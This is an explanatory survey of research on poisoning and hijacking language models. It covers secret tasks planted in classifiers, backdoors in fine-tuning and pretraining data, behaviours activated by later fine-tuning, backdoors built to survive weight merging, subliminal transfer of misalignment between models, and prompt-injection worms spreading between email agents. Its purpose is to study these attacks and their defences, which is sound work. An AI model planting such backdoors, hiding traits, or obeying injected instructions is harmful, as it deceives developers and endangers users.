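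It is also a clumsy way to harm other people who use a model, because the attacker can't choose what the model will say, or to whom, and the bad answers show no consistent goal. Overt hostility is also easy to notice. If a model misbehaves in 20 percent of its answers, a tester who asks ten suitable questions has an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one bad answer. If it misbehaves in 3 percent, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the tester would need about 100 questions for a 95 percent chance.

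Someone trying to cause misalignment by slipping bad examples into another person's dataset would need a lot of them. According to the peer-review file, the OpenAI team found that about 75 percent of the data had to be bad to cause misalignment with insecure code, and about 25 percent with medical advice. A customer who later trained the model on good data might remove the effect without knowing it was there.

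Inconsistency matters less to someone who only wants to embarrass a company or make its product untrustworthy. If a chatbot had a million conversations a day and encouraged violence in one of every thousand, it would do so a thousand times a day. Betley and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can hide the misalignment behind a backdoor, so that it appears only when a trigger is present. Even then, the attacker has little control over what the model says.

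Accidents are probably a more serious concern than attacks. Companies often fine-tune models on narrow tasks, and some of their data comes from other models whose output nobody has checked for errors. Betley and colleagues agree that the risk is low for companies that curate their data carefully. Other companies could release a misaligned model without any attacker being involved.

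## What is model hijacking, and what has it been shown to do?

In model hijacking, an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it secretly does something the attacker chose in advance. An attacker doesn't have this control over emergent misalignment. In experiments, researchers have given image classifiers and translation models a second, secret task, planted behaviours that survived safety training, and produced models that stopped refusing harmful requests only after somebody else fine-tuned them. The experiments used fairly small models and often harmless behaviours, and none compromised a model that the public was using.

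### A secret task in an image classifier

The term "model hijacking" comes from Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*. They worked with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. They assumed an attacker who can add pictures to the owner's training data but knows nothing about the model. An attacker could get this access when several organisations train a model together.

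A hijacked classifier learns both the owner's sorting task and the attacker's, but it can answer only with the owner's categories, so the attacker keeps a private list of what each category stands for in their own task. If "ship" stands for the digit 8, the attacker can submit a handwritten 8 disguised as a photograph and read the answer "ship" as 8. Both the photograph and the answer look ordinary to the owner.

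Salem and colleagues hid a digit-reading task in two models, one that recognised animals and vehicles and one that sorted photographs of celebrities. The hijacked models read 99 and 99.5 percent of the disguised digits correctly. Accuracy on the owner's task was 0.5 percentage points lower than normal in the first model and 1.2 points higher in the second. Both models read only about 10 percent of undisguised digits correctly, no better than chance, so an owner who tested them on ordinary digits would not have discovered the hidden task.

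Hijacking worked less well when the secret task was harder. When the researchers hid the celebrity task in the animal-and-vehicle model, and the animal-and-vehicle task in the celebrity model, success ranged from about 57 to 74 percent. The animal-and-vehicle model also lost 3.8 points of accuracy on its own task.

The attack needed many disguised pictures. In the main experiments, they made up about 44 percent of the animal-and-vehicle model's training set, though 17 percent was enough for digits. The disguises also left visible flaws in the pictures, and the secret task could not have more categories than the owner's task.

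Salem and colleagues name two harms. The first is that the owner may be held responsible for a service they don't know they are running. For example, an attacker could turn a harmless public classifier into a tool for guessing people's sexuality from their faces, and the owner would appear to be offering it. The second is parasitic computing, in which the attacker uses the model for free while the owner pays to run it.

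The savings on hosting were probably too small to attract many attackers. Salem and colleagues quote prices of $0.11 to $2.44 an hour for hosting a model with Google in Europe, or about $960 to $21,000 a year. To save that money, the attacker would have to train a separate model to disguise the pictures and get thousands of them into the owner's data. The risk to the owner's reputation is more serious, because an attacker might go to that trouble to frame somebody.

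### Secret tasks in translation and summaries

Si, Backes and colleagues (2023), in *Two-in-One*, extended the attack to models that write text, again assuming that the attacker can only add training data. The secret tasks all involved classifying text, such as deciding whether a film review was favourable. The hijacked model still translated or summarised the review, and the attacker could tell from the choice of words whether the model had classed it as favourable. The attacker could submit the text unaltered, unlike the pictures, which had to be disguised.

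The researchers compared each hijacked model with one trained openly for the same sorting task:

| Owner's task | Secret task | Hijacked model, percent correct | Openly trained model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Opinion of a film | 85 | 94 | 50 |
| Translation | Mood of a tweet | 55 | 69 | 33 |
| Translation | Subject of a news story | 93 | 95 | 25 |
| Translation | Matching questions and answers | 82 | 92 | 50 |
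| Summaries | Opinion of a film, short text | 90 | 94 | 50 |
| Summaries | Opinion of a film, long text | 93 | 95 | 50 |
| Continuing a news text | Opinion of a film | 67 | 94 | 50 |
| Sorting news by subject | Opinion of a film | 91 | 92 | 50 |

Hijacking did little harm to the models' performance on their owners' tasks. The translation model normally scored 28.5 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, and the hijacked versions scored between 28.2 and 29.0. Performance on summarizing text and sorting news was almost unchanged. The model that continued news text became about 11 percent worse on perplexity, a measure that is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability.

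The attack's success depended heavily on the amount of poisoned data. For film reviews, Si and colleagues added 63,450 examples to the translation model's roughly 4.5 million, or about 1.4 percent of the total. With half that number, accuracy on the secret task fell from 85 to 76 percent, and with a tenth it was 53 percent, hardly better than guessing. The poisoned translations were rather odd, because the attack had changed about 55 percent of their words. The researchers argue that an owner might not notice them, because data collected from the internet is already full of mistakes. That is plausible for 4.5 million examples that nobody reads, though an owner who checks a small dataset would be more likely to notice.

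These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Each hijacked model was built for one task, so an attacker could benefit from secretly adding another. A current chat assistant will sort film reviews for anyone who asks, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding that ability in it. Attackers would be more interested in behaviour that the owner has tried to prevent, such as answering harmful requests or revealing confidential instructions. They can also tamper with training data more easily, because developers now pretrain models on text from the public web, to which anyone can contribute.

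### Two other uses of the word

People also use "hijacking" for an attack on an AI agent, a model that can act for its user, for example by sending email. The attacker puts instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Researchers usually call this prompt injection. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent behaves normally again once the text is gone, although messages between agents can pass the instructions on.

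Others use "hijacking" to mean running a model through a stolen account or access key. The victim pays for the computing, as in Salem and colleagues' second harm, but the model still works as its developer intended. The account's owner can stop the theft by cancelling the key, which would not help with a model whose training somebody has tampered with.

### Backdoors in fine-tuning data

Salem and colleagues treat a backdoor as a special case of hijacking, in which the attacker's task is to make the model give a chosen response to a trigger. Backdoors have received much more attention than secret sorting tasks, partly because they can switch off a model's refusals for one person while leaving them in place for everyone else.

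In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor of this kind in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. They assumed that the attacker could alter some of the examples a developer uses for instruction tuning and safety training, perhaps by working for a contractor that supplies them. How often the trigger worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

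The Llama model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase. It did about as well on standard tests of ability as a model fine-tuned without the poison.

This experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could get the examples into a real developer's data, which Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied less than the poisoning of web text. The experiment also leaves open whether the backdoor would survive further safety training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning could survive such training, and were more likely to survive in larger models. But they used large amounts of malicious data and planted the backdoors at a stage that few outsiders could reach.

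### Poison that survives safety training

Web text is the most accessible target, but poison placed there has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether it could in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which they had poisoned, and then gave the models ordinary instruction and safety training. They assumed an attacker who can add documents to the pretraining data but can't control the order of those documents or any later training.

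The researchers tried to plant four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. The first was to produce gibberish in response to a trigger. After safety training, some models did this for every prompt that contained the trigger, but answered other prompts as coherently as clean models did. A website could put the trigger on its pages to stop AI systems from using them.

The second was to repeat the text of the conversation, including any confidential instructions from the company running the model. Models with more than 1 billion weights repeated more of this text than clean models did in response to a prompt written to extract it.

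A third set of models learned to favour one product over another, or to state a falsehood, such as that California is larger than Texas. These biases had no trigger, so they affected every user who asked about the subject. Both kinds of bias survived safety training. In principle anyone could discover one, but only by asking about the right product or fact.

The attack failed to produce the fourth behaviour, which was answering harmful requests when the trigger was present. After safety training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones, though the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models could not learn such a complicated pattern because they were trained on only about 5 percent of the data used in a full training run. The failure is therefore weak evidence that safety training would remove this kind of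 backdoor from a larger, fully trained model.

An attacker would also need a lot of text to poison 0.1 percent of a modern dataset, about a billion tokens for every trillion. Zhang, Rando and colleagues argue that this is still practical. They cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia, or about 0.27 percent of the data used in these experiments. The calculation assumes that the alterations escape the developer's filters. The attack that made models produce gibberish survived safety training even with only 0.001 percent of the data poisoned.

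### Do larger models need more poison?

Until recently, researchers usually expressed the amount of poison as a share of the training data. This implied that larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more text. Souly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in their main experiment.

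The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They used the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

None of the models learned the behaviour reliably from 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size. Those 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. If the number needed had grown in proportion to the training data, starting from 250 for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400.

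The researchers judged success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. A rise of more than 50 indicated noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training the rise was over 200 in all the models with 250 documents. According to charts published by Anthropic, it ended at around 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones. With 500 documents, the differences between model sizes nearly disappeared.

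One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. Another possible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it directly contradicts what the model has learned. In a smaller experiment, however, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues had taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. How quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

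The finding has attracted attention because one person could write 250 documents. However, the planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was harmless and very simple. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training, and their largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the biggest current models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing flawed code or bypassing refusals.

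More complex behaviour probably needs more examples. Si and colleagues needed tens of thousands to teach a translation model to judge film reviews it had never seen, whereas a model that produces gibberish only has to connect one phrase with one kind of output. The two experiments used different models and stages of training, so we can't tell from them how quickly the number of examples needed grows with complexity. A direct test would be to plant several behaviours of increasing difficulty in the same range of models, then give all the models safety training.

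Anthropic argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers. One reason it gives is that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, and someone who controls a single page in the dataset can simply make that page longer. This argument is weaker for an attacker who can place a few hundred documents but not several thousand. Anthropic also points out that the developer can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned text. This does help the developer, but only about one token in 620,000 was poisoned in the largest model's data, so the developer would need a good idea of what to look for.

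### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

The attacks on text models described so far all rely on poisoned data. Someone who publishes a model has more control, because they can train it however they like before anyone downloads it. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that a publisher can hide a behaviour that appears only when somebody else fine-tunes the model. That person doesn't have to enter a trigger or do anything wrong, and the attacker doesn't know in advance what data or settings the user will choose.

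The most serious of the three behaviours they planted was a loss of refusals. They tampered with two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, and then fine-tuned them on popular harmless datasets. They did the same with untouched copies, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. These are the compliance rates for the larger model:

| Data used in the later fine-tuning | Untouched model (percent) | Tampered model (percent) |
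|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| General instructions | 11.0 | 55.5 |
| Programming | 42.7 | 89.9 |
| Mathematics | 24.2 | 94.7 |
| Medical questions | 22.5 | 92.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered model looked slightly safer than the original. A company that tested it, found nothing wrong and then fine-tuned it on mathematics would end up with a model that answered nearly every harmful request. Even if the company noticed, it might well blame its own data, because fine-tuning also made the original model less safe.

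The other two behaviours were less reliable. The second was mentioning a particular brand in unrelated answers. In two small models, fine-tuning on programming, mathematics or medical questions raised the share of answers naming the brand from 0.3 percent to between 11 and 65 percent, but fine-tuning on general instructions had almost no effect. The third, refusing harmless requests, appeared in 22 to 25 percent of responses after fine-tuning on mathematics and much less often after fine-tuning on other data, probably because most fine-tuning data trains a model to answer.

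The tampered models perform close to the originals on only some tests, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe them as close in ability. The tampered 3-billion-weight model scored about the same as the original on general knowledge, but fell from 68.5 to 56.4 percent in mathematics and from 56.7 to 42.7 percent in programming. Someone who compared the two models in these subjects would see the drop but not what caused it.

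The attack also seems more fragile than the paper suggests. The team tested the advertising behaviour under different ways of fine-tuning the 1-billion-weight model. When they retrained all the weights on medical questions, the brand appeared in 44 percent of answers, compared with 9 percent when they trained an adapter instead. For mathematics the rates were 26 and 4 percent. Several other ordinary changes to the training settings reduced the effect to almost nothing. Many people fine-tune with adapters, so they might never activate the behaviour. But the team did not run the same comparison for the loss of refusals, which had been the stronger effect.

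The attack takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, so the team tried it only on models with up to 3 billion weights. Users should be able to detect the behaviour by repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning, because it emerged after a few hundred training steps.

### How hijacking differs from removing safeguards openly

A hijacked model may give the same harmful answers as a model with its safeguards removed, but hijacking depends on somebody not knowing that the model was changed. People who publish a model without refusals often advertise the change.

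| | Who is deceived | Who is harmed | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open safeguard removal | Nobody, if the publisher describes the model honestly | Mainly the public | Anyone who asks a harmful question |
| Secret task | The model's owner | The owner, and anyone the secret service affects | Someone who studies the training data or the requests |
| Backdoor | The developer and ordinary users | Users, or the public if the trigger turns off refusals | Someone who finds the poisoned data or the trigger |
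| Behaviour activated by fine-tuning | Whoever fine-tunes the model | That person and their customers | Anyone who tests the model again afterwards |

Someone who only wants a model that answers harmful requests has little reason to hijack one, because removing an open-weight model's refusals is easier. Hijacking makes more sense for an attacker who wants to influence a closed model, or to reach people who would not knowingly choose an unsafe one.

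An uncensored model can also contain a backdoor. People who download an uncensored model expect it to answer harmful requests, so those answers won't make them suspicious, and they usually get the file from a stranger. If that stranger planted a backdoor, users may pass it on by merging the model with another.

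## How does bad behaviour pass from one model to another?

Bad behaviour can pass between models when somebody merges the models' weights, when one model trains on text another produced, or when running models exchange messages. Merging and training change the resulting model's weights, so the behaviour lasts until somebody trains or edits it away. A message affects a model only while it remains in the text the model is reading.

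Researchers have demonstrated all three in experiments, but the results depend heavily on the conditions. For example, merging models usually erases an ordinary backdoor, and traits hidden in training data rarely pass to a student model built on a different base model from its teacher's.

### Merged weights

Most merging methods combine fine-tuned models that started from the same base model. The method subtracts the base's weights from each fine-tuned model's weights, which leaves the change that fine-tuning made. It then adds a combination of those changes back to the base:

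merged weights = base weights + λ₁ × change₁ + λ₂ × change₂ + …

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) expresses the common merging methods in this form, where each λ is the share of one model's change that the merged model keeps. Simple averaging of N models sets each λ to 1/N, while another popular method sets it to 0.3 regardless of the number of models. The models must have the same architecture, because otherwise their weights do not correspond and cannot be meaningfully subtracted.

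Suppose a user averages four models, and one of them contains a hidden change of size 1 in a weight that is unchanged in the other three. In the merged model the change is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.25. With ten models it would be 0.1. If the hidden behaviour needs a change of at least 0.5 to appear, the merge removes the behaviour even if nobody knew about it.

Merging dilutes useful skills in the same way, but less severely, because the models' training often overlaps and a weakened skill may still be good enough. In the experiments described next, clean merged models scored about 1 to 6 percentage points lower on each task than the specialist models they were made from.

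#### A backdoor that survives

Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that dilution defeated the existing backdoor attacks on image classifiers. Backdoors that worked well in a single model succeeded less than 20 percent of the time after merging. The team then designed a backdoor to withstand merging, and it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models. They assumed that an attacker publishes one model, which a user then merges with others built on the same base model. The attacker knows the base model, but not which other models the user will choose or how they will be merged. In the main experiment, the researchers merged three versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, each fine-tuned to classify text in a different way, such as spotting hate speech. One of the three had a backdoor that made it reply with a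 fixed, harmless word whenever the trigger appeared.

An ordinary backdoor produced the word every time before merging, but never after it, under all four merging methods tested. The backdoor designed for merging still produced the word in 92 to 100 percent of triggered cases after merging. It also worked on the two tasks that the attacker's model had not been trained on. The merged model's accuracy on normal text was at most 3.4 points below that of a clean merge, so a user who checked only accuracy would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

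Increasing the number of merged tasks from two to six did not weaken the backdoor. Reducing the malicious model's share eventually weakened it, but the backdoor still worked well at a share of one fifth. It also survived when the team merged their model with a mathematics model that NVIDIA had published.

The strongest version of an older attack also survived every merge, but survival alone is not enough for an attacker. Before merging, the malicious model got none of its own task right, so anybody who tried it out would have rejected it.

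Replying with one fixed word is a very simple planted behaviour. The team also tested a backdoor that made the model sort text wrongly, and it worked in about 96 percent of triggered cases. They didn't test whether a backdoor that switches off refusals would also survive.

Yuan and colleagues tried three defences on the merged model. Fine-tuning it on 300 clean examples had no effect on the backdoor, even when they removed some of the weights too. Having another model reword every request first cut the success rate to between 38 and 45 percent. Comparing the merged model's output with a clean model's eliminated the fixed word, but accuracy at spotting hate speech fell from 85 to 57 percent, and the wrong-sorting backdoor still worked about 70 percent of the time.

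#### Refusals after a merge

Safety training is also a change to the weights, so merging can dilute it. If only one of two models has had safety training, averaging their weights halves the change that training made. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of merging methods, points out that the same arithmetic can add safety training to a model or subtract it.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured the dilution by blending two instruction-tuned models, a Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and a Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, with their base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell, then levelled off at around the base model's score, between about 43 and 60 percent. Scores on the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. For Qwen they stayed between 60 and 62 percent, which fits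 the earlier evidence that refusals and knowledge change separately.

The paper argues that this adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and a blend is at least as safe as the base. This argument is reasonable for toxic text but less convincing for dangerous requests, because a base model is awkward to use. A blend that follows instructions well and refuses less could help a criminal more than either original model.

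Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues expressed a broader worry in the title of their 2024 paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. Later work suggests that the outcome depends mostly on which models are merged. Merging only safe models need not cause harm. In a control experiment, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair of five task-specific models built on safety-trained versions of Llama 2. The ten merged models answered almost none of the harmful requests. The requests did not include jailbreaks, so the test would have missed a weakness that appears only under attack.

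A test of this kind may also miss smaller problems. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes cases in which plain merging produced borderline answers that an automatic toxicity check would have passed, even though the merged model had drifted from the behaviour of the safety-trained model used in the merge.

An attacker can also make models that each look safe but become unsafe when merged. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrated this with nine language models and four merging methods. Each tampered model still refused harmful requests before merging, but afterwards the rate of harmful answers reached up to 85.4 percent. That figure is the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed in practice. Even so, a user cannot establish that a merged model is safe by testing the models that went into it, and has to test the merged model itself.

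### Hidden traits in training data

If a teacher model answers harmful requests and somebody trains a student model on those answers, the student can learn the bad behaviour, which is ordinary harmful fine-tuning. More surprisingly, a student can also acquire traits never mentioned in its teacher's answers, which researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described it in July 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*, and published a fuller study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

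In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy never saw the instruction about owls. When they asked for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded questions, it chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning.

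The same thing happened with four other animals and five kinds of tree. Numbers from a teacher with no stated preference had no comparable effect, and numbers from teachers that preferred other animals often made the student less likely to choose the target animal. The effect was weaker when the student wrote stories or answered multiple-choice questions, and in those tests a few students did not shift towards their teachers' preferences.

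#### From owls to misalignment

Cloud and colleagues next tested whether emergent misalignment could pass between models through numbers. They made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' experiments, then had it write number sequences. They removed any answer containing one of 34 numbers with ugly associations, such as 666, which Betley and colleagues had not done in their earlier number experiment.

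The student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to eight neutral questions nearly 10 percent of the time. The original GPT-4.1 never did, and students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1 percent of the time. One of those teachers had been trained on secure code, and another on insecure code that users had openly requested for educational purposes. The misaligned teacher's student also made false statements 2 percent more often on the TruthfulQA test.

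The researchers worded the questions to resemble the number task, with instructions about the length and layout of the answer, so the rate in ordinary conversation might differ. Format seems to affect the rate, as in other cases of emergent misalignment.

A more realistic test used written solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept a solution only if the answer was correct and a judge model detected no sign of bad intent. This removed 56 percent of the misaligned teacher's solutions, compared with 12 and 23 percent for the two well-behaved teachers. After training on the remaining solutions, the student gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, while the controls did so less than 1 percent of the time. Some of the student's answers recommended murder or supported eliminating humanity, although nothing in the training data resembled them.

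The evidence suggests that the trait did not spread through references that the filters missed. Number sequences leave little room for hidden references to owls, and a model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the same examples in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, had no effect. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the transfer, so their order carried some of the signal. The numbers also generally did not affect other models, as they should have if they meant "owl".

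#### Why imitation brings the models closer

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training a student model to imitate its teacher on any data tends to give it the teacher's other traits.

Suppose a model multiplies each number in its input *x* by a weight and adds up the results. The student and teacher start with identical weights, and then the teacher learns a trait, which changes its weights by *d*. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by *x·d*, the sum of each input number times the corresponding change. One training step to reduce the squared error changes the student's weights by

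η(*x·d*)*x*

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, we multiply this change by *d* in the same way. The overlap is

η(*x·d*)²

which can never be negative, because it is a square multiplied by a positive number. It is zero only if the teacher and student already give the same output for that input.

For example, let *d* be (1, 2), *x* be (2, 1) and η be 0.1. The outputs differ by 2 + 2 = 4, so the training step changes the student's weights by 0.1 × 4 × (2, 1), or (0.8, 0.4). The overlap between this change and *d* is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, the same as 0.1 × 4². The input was unrelated to the trait, but imitating the teacher on it moved both of the student's weights towards the teacher's.

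The full theorem extends this to any neural network. If the teacher learned its trait in one small enough training step, then one small imitation step will make the student better at what the teacher was learning, unless the student's change is exactly at right angles to the teacher's. A teacher that has learned to prefer owls will therefore shift its student towards preferring owls, even if the student sees only numbers.

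The theorem gives the direction of the movement but not its size, which could be too small to notice. Its conditions also differ from those of the experiments, where students take many steps, learn from samples of the teacher's output instead of its exact probabilities, and never see the answers that a filter removes.

#### Why the base model matters

The argument no longer holds if the teacher and student had different weights before the teacher learned its trait. Suppose that, on some input, the teacher's output was already 10 lower than the student's, and learning the trait raises it by 4. The student now learns from a total difference of −6, so the overlap with the teacher's new trait is 0.1 × 4 × (−6), or −2.4. Because the overlap is negative, imitation on this input moves the student away from the trait. Over many inputs, the movements toward and away from the trait may largely cancel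 out.

The experiments support this explanation. Students built on the same base as their teacher reliably acquired its favourite animal. Traits did not reliably pass between GPT-4.1 nano and the open-weight Qwen 2.5, or between most pairs of OpenAI models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Cloud and colleagues cite an interview in which an OpenAI developer said that these two models started from the same weights.

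Similar behaviour can partly substitute for starting from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues used a small network that recognises handwritten digits as a teacher, and trained a student on random noise to copy only some extra outputs that had no connection with digits. The student learned to recognise digits if it had the same initial weights as the teacher. When it started with different weights but first learned to imitate the untrained teacher, it reached about 37 percent accuracy, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. Developers often train one model to imitate another, so using a different base model may not always fully prevent bad behaviour from passing between them.

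In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation based on directions in a model's activations, like the refusal direction. They found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations along one direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a closely matching shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Reversing the shift in a trained student removed more than half the effect.

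This also helps explain why only some traits pass from one model to another. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in each of three models. If adding an animal's direction to an untrained model made it favour that animal, training on numbers usually did too. In Qwen, adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and none of those preferences passed to the student. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, so numbers that carry a direction from one model may have no effect on another.

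#### Does it depend on adapters?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of training adapters. The rank of an adapter limits how many independent directions of change it can learn. They trained the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher and measured how often its answers mentioned wolves. The rate was 8.9 percent before training, 1 percent after training with an adapter of rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. When they trained all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared.

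How often the model mentioned wolves also depended on the system prompt. With the rank-32 adapter, the rate fell from 50 to 13 percent when the researchers left out the standard sentence, used during training, that told the model it was Qwen. When they trained and tested a model with a sentence telling it that it was ChatGPT, the rate reached 98 percent. When they tested that same model with the Qwen sentence instead, the rate was less than 1 percent.

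This makes the effect fragile, as Nief and colleagues conclude, but also easy to miss. A sentence that happened to be in every training example can act like an accidental backdoor trigger. A tester who leaves the sentence out might see nothing wrong, even though customers using the default settings get the full effect.

Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning in language models only when they trained adapters. In their experiments, plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, failed to pass on the trait because a few very large corrections outweighed the small, consistent signal. Passing it on required a more elaborate training method that adjusts the step size for each weight.

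These results make it hard to believe the strongest reading of the theorem, that any imitation passes on a noticeable part of every trait. They do not contradict the proof, because the movement it guarantees can be tiny. They also do not show that the original GPT results came from adapters, since OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service trains models. Even if the effect requires adapters, it would still matter because many people use them.

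#### Other ways to train a student

Cloud and colleagues trained students on text that the teacher had written. Developers also use methods that give the student more information. In 2026, Askin and colleagues compared three methods, using teachers they had misaligned by training them on bad advice or criticism about medicine or sport. In the first, the student learned from the teacher's answers. In the second, it learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token in those answers. In the third, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher scored only the tokens the student had chosen.

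The training questions were harmless, and for the two methods that used the teacher's answers, another model removed any that seemed misaligned. These are the average rates of misaligned answers for students based on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The untouched model's rate was 6.7 percent and the teachers' average was 83.3 percent:

| Training method | Questions on many subjects (percent) | Mathematics problems (percent) |
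|---|---|---|
| Learn from the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Match the teacher's probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Teacher scores the student's answers | 67.2 | 24.5 |

The result for on-policy distillation is the most striking, because the student never trained on text the teacher had written. Askin and colleagues tested whether misalignment spread only because the teacher rewarded the few bad answers the student already produced. They filtered out the student's misaligned answers before each update. This removed 15 to 20 percent of the answers, but after three rounds of training the student was as misaligned as it was without the filter.

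These rates are not directly comparable with the 10 percent in the number experiment, because ordinary answers can contain subtle bad advice that a filter misses. Some of the transfer may therefore not have been hidden. Mathematics problems give a cleaner test. The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on correct solutions from the problem collection, which the teacher had not written. A developer who read those solutions would have found only correct mathematics, but the student still gave misaligned answers 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent with the teacher's own solutions.

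Askin and colleagues also separated the influence of the teacher from that of the text. They used two teachers based on Qwen 3, with 14 billion weights. One had learned to give bad medical tutoring and the other to write bad summaries about sport. Students of the medical tutor gave misaligned answers about 52 percent of the time, whichever teacher had written the text, compared with 13 to 16 percent for students of the other teacher. The choice of training questions affected how much misalignment was passed on, but the teacher largely determined the kinds of task in which it appeared.

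Good behaviour passes on in the same way, apparently more easily than bad. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students a well-behaved teacher, all three methods brought the students close to the original model's behaviour. This could work even with the kind of harmful text that had misaligned the student, as long as the well-behaved teacher supplied the probabilities. Bad teachers passed on only part of their misalignment, possibly because the models' earlier safety training made good behaviour easier to restore than to remove.

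#### When a different trait passes on

A student can also acquire a trait slightly different from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities, and measured how the student's probabilities changed for 30 possible answers in each category. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

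In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's preference, and in 508 the answers that gained most included one from the same group, such as a similar colour or a related animal. The pattern appeared in five open-weight models and with several kinds of training data, including chemical symbols and computer code.

Zhao and Zhong measured gains as ratios, which can exaggerate changes in unlikely answers. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent is tenfold, while a rise from 10 to 60 percent is only sixfold. They report that the pattern persisted when they ranked the answers by final probability, so the choice of measure does not explain the pattern. The traits were all harmless preferences, and each student shared its teacher's base model. If the same pattern holds for misalignment, a developer who knows a teacher's particular fault should also test the student for related ones.

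### Messages between running agents

AI agents can influence each other through prompt injection, without any training. Instructions hidden in a message can spread from one agent to the next if they include a command to copy them into the agent's own messages.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed in a laboratory that hidden instructions can spread between email assistants. A specially written message made one assistant copy the instructions into an email it sent, and the assistant that received the email could then do the same.

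How far such a message spreads depends on how many new agents obey it for each one already affected. If each affected agent sends the message to ten new agents and 15 percent of them obey, it adds 1.5 cases on average, and the fifth round produces about 7.6 new cases for every original one. If only 5 percent obey, each affected agent adds 0.5 cases and the spread dies out. A defence that stops most copies could therefore end an outbreak even if it misses some. Agents that read each other's messages repeatedly, or keep them in a shared memory, would be harder to protect.

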